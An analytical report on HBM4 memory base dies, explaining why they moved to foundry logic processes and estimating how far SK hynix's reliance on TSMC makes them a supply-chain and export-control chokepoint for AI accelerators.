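# Foundry-made HBM base dies as a chokepoint for AI chip supply and export control

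## What the base die does and why HBM4 put it on a logic process

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits directly beside a processor and exchanges data with it at very high speed. All the leading AI processors, called accelerators, use it. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it. TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025) put SK hynix at 59% of shipments in 2025 and the other two at about 20% each.

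The base die is the lowest chip in the stack, and it passes signals between the memory above it and the processor. For years the memory makers produced this chip themselves. With HBM4, which reached the market in early 2026, SK hynix began buying its base dies from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Samsung switched to its own foundry business, and Micron still makes its own base dies.

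The United States already restricts exports of HBM to China, where the memory maker CXMT is developing its own. A foundry-made base die adds a supplier that SK hynix did not need before, and possibly a new point where a government could hold up production. A chokepoint is a production stage that has few suppliers and no quick substitute, and that a government can reach by law. Whether the base die is one depends first on what it does and how much it needs a foundry's process.

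*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains why AI developers care so much about HBM. To produce each token (a word or part of one), an accelerator running a language model reads from HBM the model's weights and a record of the conversation that grows with every token. If the data arrive too slowly, the arithmetic circuits stand idle. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second, limits most work of this kind, so faster arithmetic would not help.

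### From the core dies to the processor

The upper part of the stack consists of core dies, which are chips of DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers. The HBM4 standard, published by the memory standards body JEDEC in April 2025, allows 4, 8, 12 or 16 core dies and up to 64 gigabytes per stack. According to TrendForce, a core die is 30 to 50 micrometres thick, and a whole stack of 12 or 16 is 775 micrometres thick.

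Through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal connections that run vertically through the chips, carry data, commands and power. Tiny solder joints called micro-bumps connect each chip to the next. At the Hot Chips processor design conference, SK hynix listed more than 20,000 TSVs and 16,148 base micro-bumps for its HBM4, which measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres (ServeTheHome, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

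*RoMe* (2025), a paper on memory for language models, describes how the processor reads data. Each core die contains banks, which are blocks of memory cells with their own access circuits. A bank fetches 256 bits and sends them through a buffer shared with neighbouring banks, then over a common bus to the TSVs and down to the base die. There the data reach the PHY, or physical interface, a block of circuits that sends signals over the wires to the processor and receives signals from it. The processor has a matching PHY at its edge.

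The processor and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a layer of silicon or organic material with very fine wiring that connects them. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, needs more than a thousand wires to its processor. Patel and colleagues point out that neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can hold wires that densely. CoWoS is TSMC's method for assembling the processor and memory stacks on an interposer.

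In standard HBM, the memory controller, which sits on the processor rather than the base die, schedules this traffic. It holds each request until the right bank is ready, orders the commands to keep the data wires busy, enforces DRAM's timing rules, and refreshes the cells so they keep their contents (Yogananda and Li, *Beyond Host-Side Control*, 2026). Some custom designs now move the controller into the base die.

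### The work of the base die

The PHY, which handles input and output, is the largest block on a standard base die, Samsung's engineers said in the talk covered in ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Its size depends on how many wires it has to drive and how fast.

The base die also routes data between the TSVs and the PHY, which connects to the processor. *DL-PIM* (2025), a paper on processing inside memory, places the TSVs in the central area of the base die, where they deliver signals, power and ground to the chips above. Data therefore have to cross part of the base die between the TSVs and the PHY, through repeaters that restore the signal but use power and add delay. Much of the rest of a standard base die is passive wiring, because the die has to be about as large as the core dies that rest on it, even if its own circuits need less space.

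The base die also carries test and repair circuits, including direct-access ports that let engineers reach the memory without going through the processor. A 2016 Hot Chips presentation by Tran, of SK hynix, listed self-test and the repair of faulty cells and micro-bumps among the features available after a stack was in its final package. These features matter because faults in a stack are expensive. Patel and colleagues use a simple rule that multiplies the success rates of the bonds. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, a stack of 12 core dies on a base die, with 12 bonds, comes out sound about 89% of the time. SK hynix tests every finished stack before it goes onto an interposer, since a bad one would waste the much costlier assembly around it.

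The base die determines what an HBM stack can connect to. JEDEC is preparing a variant of HBM4, called SPHBM4, that uses the same DRAM chips but a different base die, which lets it mount on a standard organic substrate.

Up to HBM3E, memory makers built base dies with the same kind of manufacturing process as the core dies. SK hynix (2024) called its version "a proprietary technology". A DRAM process is designed primarily for memory cells, and its transistors and wiring are poor compared with those of a logic process, which manufacturers tune for fast transistors. These limits were tolerable while the base die mainly passed signals along. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) write in *ISSCC 2026* that a logic process offers smaller transistors, more of them per square millimetre, and more metal layers for wiring. As an example of the older process's limits, they report that the self-test engine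 in Samsung's HBM3E had so little area and power available that it could run only a small set of fixed patterns.

### Twice the wires, less energy for each bit

The bandwidth of a stack follows from two numbers, the width of the interface in bits and the speed of each pin:

bandwidth (gigabytes per second) = width (bits) × speed per pin (gigabits per second) ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. HBM3E has 1,024 data pins and HBM4 has 2,048. The results below use the pin speeds that Samsung (2026) gives for its own products and the 8 gigabits per second in JEDEC's standard.

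| Stack | Width (bits) | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, Samsung's maximum | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 |
| HBM4, JEDEC standard | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 |
| HBM4, Samsung's regular speed | 2,048 | 11.7 | 2,995 |
| HBM4, Samsung's maximum | 2,048 | 13 | 3,328 |

JEDEC gives HBM4's pin speed as 8 gigabits per second, which works out to about 2 terabytes per second over a 2,048-bit interface. Ahmad and colleagues quote the same bandwidth but put the pin speed at 6.4 gigabits per second, which would give only 1.6 terabytes per second.

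Most of HBM4's extra bandwidth comes from its wider interface. A 1,024-bit interface would need to run at 16 gigabits per second on every pin to match the HBM4 standard, and at 26 to match Samsung's best. Doubling the number of wires avoided those speeds but made the base die harder to design, especially the side that faces the processor. *Hot Chips 2026: Samsung and HBM Base Die Opportunities* (Chips and Cheese, 2026) explains that designers can raise bandwidth between the core dies and the base die fairly easily with more and denser TSVs. To raise it between the base die and the processor, they have to enlarge the PHY, which already takes up more area than anything else on the base die.

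HBM4 has the same length of edge for its connections as HBM3E, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so twice as many data wires have to leave the stack along that edge. In the model that Yogananda and Li use, the processor's PHY for one HBM4 stack is 8 millimetres wide and 2.5 millimetres deep, which gives 256 data wires per millimetre of edge. Wires packed this densely need several metal layers to cross one another, and a DRAM process has few.

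Higher speeds made the routing harder still. JEDEC set the HBM4 standard at 8 gigabits per second, below what the fastest HBM3E already reached. TrendForce reported in I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* that Nvidia had asked its suppliers for 10. Samsung now ships HBM4 that runs at 11.7. A bit occupies a wire for 125 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at 8 gigabits per second but only 85 at 11.7. Small differences in delay between core dies or between TSVs use up part of that time, and slow transistors in the base die use up more.

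The interface also draws power. Yogananda and Li assume that a conventional wide interface uses 0.9 picojoules per useful bit. That comes to about 15 watts per stack at the standard's 2,048 gigabytes per second, and 24 watts at Samsung's maximum. On an accelerator with eight stacks, the interfaces alone would draw between 118 and 192 watts. Yogananda and Li assume that half of this power is used in the base die, where the heat is also a problem because the die lies directly beneath the DRAM. Above 85 °C the memory needs refreshing twice as often, which leaves less time for reading and writing.

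The most effective remedy is to lower the voltage, because the energy needed to switch a wire rises with the square of the voltage. HBM3E's interface runs at 1.1 volts. JEDEC's HBM4 standard allows 0.7 to 0.9 volts, and Samsung chose 0.75. Logic processes are designed to make transistors that work quickly at such voltages. Samsung also found that the repeaters between the TSVs and the PHY used less power and caused less delay with each more advanced logic process. Its new base die also has room for a programmable self-test engine, which can issue every JEDEC command at full speed and so reproduce the access patterns of real workloads.

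### How far the logic process was necessary

An HBM4 base die needs better transistors (CMOS) and wiring (metallization) than a memory plant usually provides. A foundry is the obvious place to get them, but evidently not the only one. Micron designs and manufactures its HBM4 base die in-house and reports speeds above 11 gigabits per second, which it attributes to "advanced CMOS and advanced metallization". Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4, HBM4E* calls it "close to impossible" to route a 2,048-bit base die on a DRAM process. That may be true of the processes that memory makers used for HBM3E, but Micron's die shows that it is not true of every process a memory maker can use.

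SK hynix gave a different reason in 2024, when it announced its agreement with TSMC. It said it wanted to fit more functions into limited space and offer customised HBM, and did not mention routing. The announcement was publicity and may leave out other reasons, but it suggests that SK hynix had in mind the designs that would follow the standard part.

HBM4's gains come from the DRAM core dies as well as the base die. Samsung reports 40% better power efficiency than HBM3E and attributes it to low-voltage TSVs, an improved power network, and low-power design in the core dies. Ahmad and colleagues describe a calibration scheme that measures and corrects each channel's delay after power-up, which by itself raised the data rate from 7.8 to 9.4 gigabits per second. They link the top speed of 13 gigabits per second to a fourfold increase in TSVs and to circuits that compensate for variation between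 core dies. A company with an excellent base die and mediocre DRAM would not get Samsung's results, so an estimate that credits the base die with all of HBM4's gains would overstate how much a foundry could withhold.

### TSMC's figures

At a European symposium in May 2024, TSMC presented two logic processes for HBM4 base dies (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes*). N12FFC+ is the cheaper one, a 12-nanometre-class process descended from TSMC's older 16-nanometre generation. N5 is a much more advanced 5-nanometre process. According to TSMC, N5 needs 39% of the area that N12FFC+ does. It also runs 1.55 times as fast at the same power or uses 35% of the power at the same speed, and designers can choose a balance between the two.

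These are the foundry's own figures, from a presentation to prospective customers. They also compare one logic process with another, so they don't show how much a memory maker gains by giving up its DRAM process. TSMC published figures for that step in November 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025), citing the German outlet HardwareLUXX, reports TSMC's claim that moving from the DRAM process of HBM3E to N12 lowers the operating voltage from 1.1 to 0.8 volts and makes the base die about 1.5 times as efficient. The claim is plausible. Switching energy scales with the square of voltage, so the lower voltage alone would cut it by 47%. That would make the die nearly 1.9 times as efficient if all its power scaled this way, but some of it does not.

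The area figure matters less for a standard base die, because the die has to support the core dies and smaller circuits would only leave empty space on it. N5 is useful when a customer has something to put in that space, such as a memory controller. SK hynix, the market leader, chose TSMC's N12 for its standard base die, where the cheaper process was good enough. Samsung used its own more advanced 4-nanometre process, at a higher cost.

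The HBM4 stacks now on sale sit beside the processor and do not depend on direct bonding, a technique that would place the memory on top of the processor. According to Shilov's account of the symposium, only N5 base dies used with direct bonding need connections 6 to 9 micrometres apart. TrendForce's 2025 primer gives that spacing for HBM4 base dies in general, which makes them sound harder to build than they are. Tom's Hardware observed that by November 2025 neither TSMC nor its partners mentioned the direct-bonding project at TSMC's European forum.

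### Four tests for a chokepoint

A part can be a chokepoint for one company but not another. SK hynix's current HBM4 depends on TSMC's N12 process, while Micron's does not. Identifying a chokepoint therefore requires naming a buyer and a government, then establishing how many suppliers there are, how long a substitute would take, how much performance the buyer would lose without the part, and which government can restrict the supplier's sales.

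A 12-nanometre-class process is old by the standards of logic chips, and more companies have a comparable process than have ever delivered an HBM4 base die. The number of relevant suppliers is somewhere between those two counts, since it includes only companies that could deliver a working base die for a particular stack within the time the buyer can wait.

A dispute over another part of HBM production shows how long that wait can be. Until the autumn of 2024, the South Korean toolmaker Hanmi supplied all of SK hynix's thermocompression bonders, the machines that attach the chips in a stack. SK hynix then placed a large order with a rival, Hanwha, and in April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants. According to Patel and colleagues, SK hynix was at most months from being unable to ship its most important products. Hanwha's machines had not arrived, and bonders from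 a third supplier did not work for the 12-high HBM3E. Hanmi resumed service after SK hynix placed a small order with it. Hanmi had leverage only until a competitor's machines qualified, and its competitors were already improving theirs.

Base dies may follow a similar course. SK hynix is reportedly considering Intel as a second source, according to TrendForce (2026), citing the Korean newspaper Herald Business. The same report estimates that a TSMC base die costs three to four times as much as one of SK hynix's own core dies, which gives SK hynix a good reason to look elsewhere. The plan would begin with the next generation, HBM4E, and keep TSMC for the current one. If the report is right, SK hynix apparently sees a change of generation as the time to bring in another foundry.

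By the bandwidth formula, a buyer that had to fall back on HBM3E at 9.6 gigabits per second per pin would have 40% less bandwidth per stack than the HBM4 standard provides, and 63% less than Samsung's fastest HBM4. But a buyer without access to the best process might still get a mediocre base die with the full 2,048 bits, and at only 4.8 gigabits per second per pin, that stack would equal the fastest HBM3E in the table. Estimates of the lost performance should therefore use the best part the buyer could actually obtain, which is often worse than the leader's but better than nothing.

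Hanmi put pressure on SK hynix without any government's involvement, but governments can also restrict suppliers that operate in their territory. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so it may be able to restrict a factory even if the local government doesn't want to interfere. Taiwan could have leverage over SK hynix's HBM4 stacks because TSMC makes their base dies, but not over Samsung's, whose base dies come from Samsung's own foundry.

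## HBM4 in production: who makes the base dies and where

Of the three companies that sell HBM4, only SK hynix would have to stop making it if TSMC stopped delivering base dies. The effect would depend on SK hynix's market share and on whether the accelerators that use its memory could otherwise be made without Taiwan.

### Three sources of base dies

SK hynix showed its HBM4 at TSMC's North America Technology Symposium in 2026. DIGITIMES, citing Korean media, reported that the stack combines a 12-nanometre base die from TSMC with core dies made on a fifth-generation 10-nanometre-class DRAM process. The Korean makers call this DRAM generation 1b and the next one 1c, while Micron calls them 1β and 1γ.

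Samsung chose a newer process for both the core dies and the base die. It was the first company to use 1c core dies in HBM4, and it makes the base die on its own 4-nanometre process (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). The choice was risky because a new DRAM process usually has a lower yield than an established one. Samsung began commercial shipments to its largest customer in February 2026. It has long advertised a "one-stop solution", with memory, chip design, foundry and packaging all in one company (권, 2026, *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*). Samsung can therefore complete an HBM4 stack without a Taiwanese chip.

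Micron says it makes its own HBM4 base dies, but Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Does It Again... 'World's First' Mass Production of HBM4* reports that both SK hynix and Micron make theirs on TSMC's 5- or 12-nanometre process. On a results call in June 2025, transcribed as Micron's *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Micron described the HBM4 base die as "internally developed and manufactured". In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), from that September, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra listed an "in-house advanced CMOS base die" among the strengths of HBM4. He also said TSMC would manufacture the base dies for both the standard and customised versions of HBM4E.

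TSMC makes none of the base dies in the HBM4 that Micron now sells. TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026) dates the start of Micron's volume production with TSMC to 2027, for HBM4E. The two generations are easy to confuse because in 2024 a TSMC director named Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as partners for HBM4, according to Shilov, and later headlines linking Micron to TSMC did not always make clear that the order was for HBM4E.

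Some sources say that Micron uses a DRAM process for its base die. That is plausible for a memory company, but Micron says only "advanced CMOS", a term that covers the transistors in both logic and memory chips. It has not said which factory makes the die. Making the die in-house does not seem to have slowed Micron down. In notes on a Micron presentation, S&P Global (2026) reports that shipments for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 accelerator platform, began in March and were growing about twice as fast as those of 12-high HBM3E had, with yields ahead of plan. A memory maker that cannot buy from TSMC, such as CXMT, might also try making its own base dies.

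| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core dies in HBM4 | 1b | 1c | 1β |
| Base die in HBM4 | TSMC, 12 nm | Own foundry, 4 nm | In-house, node not stated |
| Where the base die comes from | Probably Taiwan | South Korea | Not stated |
| Plans for HBM4E and custom HBM | TSMC, with Intel reported as a possible second source | Own foundry, with TSMC as an option for custom designs | TSMC |

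Even without TSMC, Micron depends on Taiwan for some of its memory. Mehrotra said in September 2025 that the company's supply of 1γ DRAM came from its fabs in Taiwan. Micron had just installed an extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machine, which patterns the most advanced chips, at its fab in Japan so that it could make 1γ there too. HBM4 uses the older 1β, so his remark doesn't show where its core dies are made. But HBM4E will use 1γ, according to S&P Global, so Micron's next generation could need Taiwan for the base die and some of the core dies.

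### How much HBM4 depends on TSMC

There is no public count of the HBM4 stacks each company ships. The closest substitute is the quarterly table in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), which gives companies' shares of revenue from all generations of HBM.

| Quarter | SK hynix's share of HBM revenue | Samsung's share | Micron's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
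| Third quarter of 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

If each company's share of HBM4 matched its share of HBM overall, half of HBM4 by revenue would use TSMC base dies, and the other half would come from Samsung and Micron.

This estimate is weak because the table mostly describes an older product, HBM3E. Counterpoint Research notes that most HBM revenue still came from HBM3E, and expected HBM4 shipments to become visible only in the second half of 2026. SK hynix makes the base dies for its HBM3E itself, so the share of all HBM revenue that depended on TSMC was much lower than 50%. That share equals HBM4's share of HBM revenue, which was below one half, multiplied by SK hynix's share of HBM4. Even if SK hynix's share of HBM4 was as high as two thirds, less than one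 third of HBM revenue depended on TSMC. This fraction will rise as HBM4 replaces HBM3E.

SK hynix's share of HBM4 could be higher or lower than its share of all HBM. Samsung gained 12 percentage points in a single quarter, soon after it started shipping HBM4, which suggests that Samsung may do better in HBM4 than in HBM as a whole. But in September 2025 TrendForce forecast that SK hynix would remain the dominant HBM4 supplier to Nvidia in 2026, according to I-Connect007. Borecraft's *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin* gives SK hynix a share of about two thirds, which it attributes to a January 2026 TrendForce report. Because this figure comes secondhand from a blog partly drafted by AI, covers only one customer, and predates most of the shipments, it is better used as an upper limit than as an estimate.

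Prices also distort the revenue shares. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that the average price of HBM fell over the year because HBM3E became cheaper and HBM4 arrived late. A company that sells mostly HBM3E loses revenue share when HBM3E prices drop, even if it ships as many stacks as before. Revenue share therefore probably understates SK hynix's share of stacks.

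Probably 40% to 67% of HBM4 uses TSMC base dies. The lower end is a guess that allows for further gains by Samsung. SK hynix is TSMC's one large customer for HBM4 base dies. TSMC's share is likely to be higher for HBM4E, because Micron will also become a customer, giving TSMC two of the three HBM suppliers. Based on shares for the second quarter of 2026, those two would together account for 68%.

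### The route of an SK hynix stack

For the SK hynix HBM4 stacks used in Nvidia accelerators, TSMC processes the base-die wafers in Taiwan and sends them to SK hynix. SK hynix places the core dies on top, joins and encloses them, and tests the result. The finished stacks then return to Taiwan, where TSMC mounts them beside the processor using its CoWoS method. The Taiwanese columnist 陳 (2026), in *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2*, describes the same route for NVHBM, a custom memory that Nvidia is planning.

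SK hynix handles the middle of the route. It makes the core dies and joins the stack using MR-MUF, which melts all the solder joints at once and then fills the gaps between the chips with a moulding compound. 陳 attributes SK hynix's lead in earlier generations to this method. SK hynix can make and store core dies while it waits for base dies, but it cannot finish an HBM4 stack without a base die because the core dies are stacked on top of it.

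The HBM stack then goes back to TSMC for advanced packaging, which the company has concentrated in Taiwan. TechNews' *台積電先進封裝廠 5 地開花，傳評估中科二林設廠未獲證實* (2026) lists TSMC's advanced packaging plants in Taoyuan, Hsinchu, Miaoli, Taichung and Tainan, with another under construction in Chiayi. In *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, the commentator 黃 (2026) expects CoWoS capacity to reach 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and writes that the lines are already fully booked into 2027. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 and AMD's MI300 all need advanced packaging.

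SK hynix is building a packaging plant in Indiana and plans to begin mass production of next-generation HBM there in the second half of 2029, according to 高 (2026), in *台積電爆滿又漲價！ 韓媒爆SK海力士找英特爾代工HBM*. The plant will stack chips made elsewhere, so it would shift the stacking out of Korea without changing where SK hynix buys its base-die wafers.

### Whether another TSMC fab could take over

Neither TSMC nor SK hynix appears to have named the fab that makes the base dies. Taiwan is the likely place. TSMC's *fab capacity* page lists six large fabs for 12-inch wafers, all in Taiwan, and three smaller operations for such wafers abroad, in Nanjing, Arizona and Kumamoto. A fourth, in Dresden, is under construction. Three of these four foreign sites have or plan a process of the 12-nanometre class:

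| Site | 12 nm-class production | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing, China | Running, together with 16 nm, at about 24,000 wafers a month | Lies in China |
| Kumamoto, Japan | Due to ramp up by the end of 2026 | New line, planned for car and image-processing chips |
| Dresden, Germany | Later in the decade | Equipment arrives only in 2027 |

The Nanjing figure is approximate and comes from a vendor's page, DiskMFR's *TSMC Global Fab Capacity and Process Node Overview*. The dates for Kumamoto and Dresden come from a Counterpoint analysis that Finviz republished as *Taiwan Semiconductor Shrinks Old Chip Lines, Goes All-In On Next-Gen Tech*. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* also lists a second Kumamoto fab, intended for processes down to 3 nanometres, but construction there has stalled. TSMC is fitting out its next Arizona fabs for 3 nanometres and below, so Arizona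 could make later base dies but is a poor site for the current one.

Nanjing is the only foreign site that has made chips of this class for years. It would help as a backup if an earthquake or a contaminated batch of chemicals stopped one fab in Taiwan. In a conflict between China and Taiwan, it would be nearly useless to SK hynix because the Chinese government would control the site and its exports. Kumamoto would be safer, and Japan is close to SK hynix's plants. But base dies need TSVs, which ordinary car chips do not, so a 12-nanometre line may lack some of the necessary equipment.

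The companies have not published how long it takes to requalify a base die. TSMC runs its six large fabs under a shared management system that, according to TSMC, allows "lower-cost product requalification". All six are in Taiwan, so the system protects well against a disruption at one fab but not against one that affects the whole island.

Two other cases give a rough idea of how long a move to another TSMC fab would take. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia raised the speed it required of HBM4 to more than 11 gigabits per second per pin. In a February 2026 report listed by I-Connect007, TrendForce expected validation to finish in the second quarter, which is about three quarters for stacks from lines that were already running. The speed change may have forced some redesign, which a move to a sister fab would avoid, but SK hynix and Nvidia would both have to test the new production line.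 In the second case, which concerns packaging, 黃 estimates that validating and moving CoWoS work to Intel or Samsung would take two to three years or more. That involves a change of company and method, so a move within TSMC should be faster. A fair guess is several quarters for a fab that already runs the right process with TSVs, and probably more than a year for one that still has to install it.

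### Base dies for one million accelerators

How much factory space SK hynix would need to replace can be worked out from the size of the die. The calculation below takes one million accelerators with eight stacks each, all from SK hynix. The base die is the widest chip in the stack, so the calculation uses the footprint of SK hynix's HBM4, 140.8 square millimetres, as its area. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies on a round wafer:

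dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter (300 millimetres) and A is the die's area. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The result is 502 − 56, or 446 dies.

TSMC does not publish the yield of its base dies, so the calculation assumes 90%. It keeps Patel and colleagues' stacking success rate of 99% per bond, at which 88.6% of 12-high stacks are sound and each failed stack wastes a good base die.

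| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound stacks needed | 1,000,000 × 8 | 8.0 million |
| Good base dies needed | 8.0 million ÷ 0.886 | 9.03 million |
| Good base dies per wafer | 446 × 0.90 | 401 |
| Wafers needed | 9.03 million ÷ 401 | about 22,500 |

Allowing for the roughly 6% of dies lost to the wafer's unusable rim and the gaps left for the saw would raise the total from 22,500 to about 24,000 wafers. Pessimistic yields of 80% for the base die and 70% for the stack would raise it to 32,000, before allowing for those lost dies. None of these changes affects the conclusion much. TSMC and its subsidiaries had an annual capacity of more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025, and 22,500 is 0.13% of that. It is also slightly less than one month's output at Nanjing, if DiskMFR's figure is right.

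Other parts of the same million accelerators need far more wafers than the base dies do. Each 12-high stack contains 12 core dies nearly the same size as the base die, so at similar yields the DRAM would take roughly 270,000 wafers. CoWoS would take up to 150,000 if each accelerator filled the largest current package, which is 5.5 reticles, and if packages covered only 45% of each wafer, as 黃 estimates. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. At 150,000 wafers, the accelerators would use more than a month of the total CoWoS capacity that 黃 expects at the end of 2026.

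A shortage of base dies would therefore come from delays in qualifying a fab, not from a lack of factory space. The volume is also small enough that SK hynix could easily stockpile base dies, keeping enough for a million accelerators in a single warehouse. It would have to pay for them in advance and would lose money if a new generation made them obsolete, but a reserve of several months would cover much of the time needed to qualify another TSMC fab. Whether SK hynix holds such a reserve is not public, so any estimate of the harm from an interruption has to allow for the possibility.

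### Added and existing dependence on Taiwan

Moving production of foundry-made HBM base dies to Taiwan changes little for most accelerators. An accelerator needs a processor, packaging and memory, and the scarcest of the three limits how many a company can finish. If a blockade or a war stopped all of TSMC's work in Taiwan, Nvidia would lose both its processors and its CoWoS packaging, so it could not use even a large stock of HBM4 from SK hynix.

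The base die matters more when the processor and packaging come from elsewhere, or when an interruption affects only base dies. The table shows what would happen in each case once stocks ran out.

| Accelerator | All TSMC work in Taiwan stops | Only base-die deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| Processor or packaging from Taiwan, SK hynix HBM4 | Stops, and would stop without the base die too | Stops because of the base die |
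| Processor or packaging from Taiwan, Samsung HBM4 | Stops | Continues |
| Processor and packaging from elsewhere, SK hynix HBM4 | Stops because of the base die | Stops because of the base die |
| Processor and packaging from elsewhere, Samsung HBM4 | Continues | Continues |

A processor that TSMC makes in Arizona and packages in Taiwan belongs in the first two rows. A company's processors fall outside those rows only if both steps are done outside Taiwan, for example by Intel's or Samsung's foundry and packaging businesses. With HBM3E, such a company could buy memory from any of the three suppliers without depending on TSMC. With HBM4, that is no longer true if it buys from SK hynix, the largest of the three. This increases Taiwan's hold on the supply chain and weakens the case for building processor and packaging plants outside Taiwan as insurance, unless the memory does not depend on Taiwan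 either.

But the addition is smaller than SK hynix's market share suggests. If all of TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped, most of the demand for HBM would disappear too. Samsung stacks meant for accelerators that TSMC could no longer package would be available to the few companies that could still build accelerators. These companies would have to test their processors with Samsung's memory and might have to outbid others for it, but there would probably be enough. Micron's stacks would also help, to the extent that their core dies are made outside Taiwan.

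An interruption limited to base dies would be worse for memory buyers, because demand would stay as high as before. Samsung and Micron could not quickly replace SK hynix's lost output. Micron had already allocated its whole 2026 HBM supply by the end of 2025, according to S&P Global, and a bit of HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. SK hynix could partly compensate by making more HBM3E. It uses 1b DRAM for both HBM3E and HBM4, so it could switch some of the same lines back to HBM3E core dies and stack them on base dies it makes itself. Those stacks would be slower and would suit only accelerators designed for them, so Vera Rubin, which needs HBM4, could not use them.

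Memory stockpiles also become less useful as insurance. A government or cloud company might keep a reserve of HBM so that accelerator production outside Taiwan could continue in a crisis. SK hynix could refill a reserve of HBM3E from Korea, but it could refill a reserve of HBM4 only until its base dies ran out. The reserve's owner could address this by stocking base dies as well or by buying some of the HBM from Samsung.

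The narrow case is also the one in which a government could use base dies as leverage. Taiwan could restrict base-die exports to put pressure on SK hynix while TSMC went on making processors. This would seriously hurt Taiwan too, because TSMC's most valuable packages are worthless without HBM, and SK hynix and Samsung together had 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If South Korea responded by withholding HBM, TSMC would run short of memory about as soon as SK hynix ran short of base dies. This mutual dependence makes an open dispute between Taiwan and South Korea unlikely, but it gives less protection against an accident or against a third government that restricts base dies for its own reasons.

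### Intel as a second source

Herald Economy's *SK하이닉스, 차세대 HBM ‘베이스 다이’ 인텔에도 맡긴다* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that SK hynix might use Intel's foundry for its HBM4E base dies. SK hynix responded that it could not confirm details of its technology plans and that parts of the report were untrue, according to IT之家's *SK海力士回应“考虑由英特尔制造HBM基础裸片* (2026). It did not say which parts. The response does not rule out talks with Intel, though any talks may not lead to a deal.

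SK hynix has good reasons to want an alternative to TSMC. If a TSMC base die costs three to four times as much as a core die, it accounts for 20% to 25% of the cost of the chips in a 12-high stack (3 ÷ 15 to 4 ÷ 16). SK hynix also sells much of its HBM under long contracts, which makes it hard to pass on higher costs immediately, as 许 points out in *为降低HBM成本，SK海力士被曝评估英特尔代工方案*.

TSMC may also raise prices by 5% to 10% from 2027 on processes of 7 nanometres and below and on some 12-nanometre-class processes, according to 高. By the same arithmetic, that would add 1% to 2.5% to the cost of the chips in a stack, which by itself would hardly justify a new foundry. The high starting price, TSMC's nearly full lines and the more expensive process that SK hynix may use for HBM4E are better explanations.

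Intel needs outside customers for its foundry. 高 puts the foundry's revenue at $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with about $293 million, or 5%, coming from outside customers. In June Intel hired Lee Seok-hee, a former chief executive of SK hynix, to run advanced packaging and the later stages of production at the foundry. SK hynix is also testing its memory with EMIB, Intel's alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and with two versions of CoWoS. According to 许, an SK hynix packaging executive said this at Hot Chips, so the evidence is firmer than the anonymous claims about base dies. If both projects succeeded, a company could buy SK hynix memory and have it packaged without any step in Taiwan.

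To use Intel as a second foundry alongside TSMC, SK hynix would have to redesign its base die for Intel's process, because each foundry has its own design rules and circuit libraries. It would also have to take the new stack through testing with each customer. This work costs money, and *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026) questions the assumption that a second source is automatically cheaper. Even so, the prospect of a second source may help SK hynix in price talks with TSMC before Intel has made any wafers.

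How much Intel would reduce reliance on Taiwan depends on how SK hynix divided the work. If both foundries made base dies for the same standard product, Intel could increase its output when TSMC stopped. 许 describes a different arrangement, in which SK hynix would match foundries to the needs of particular customers. TSMC might then make the base die for one customer's custom memory and Intel the base die for another's. SK hynix would have two sources, but each customer would still have only one, so a stoppage at TSMC would affect the customers whose base dies it makes as much as before.

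Other companies are moving towards TSMC at the same time. 권 reports that Samsung is keeping TSMC's process open as an option for custom HBM and would put its own DRAM on a TSMC base die if a customer asked. Samsung has signed no firm contract. Micron's switch to TSMC is definite. If market shares from the second quarter of 2026 carried over to HBM4E and Intel took an illustrative 30% of SK hynix's base dies, TSMC would keep 35 percentage points of the market from SK hynix and gain 18 from Micron. Its total would be 53%, compared with 50% in HBM4 on the same shares. TSMC's share would shrink only if Intel took more than 36% of SK hynix's orders.

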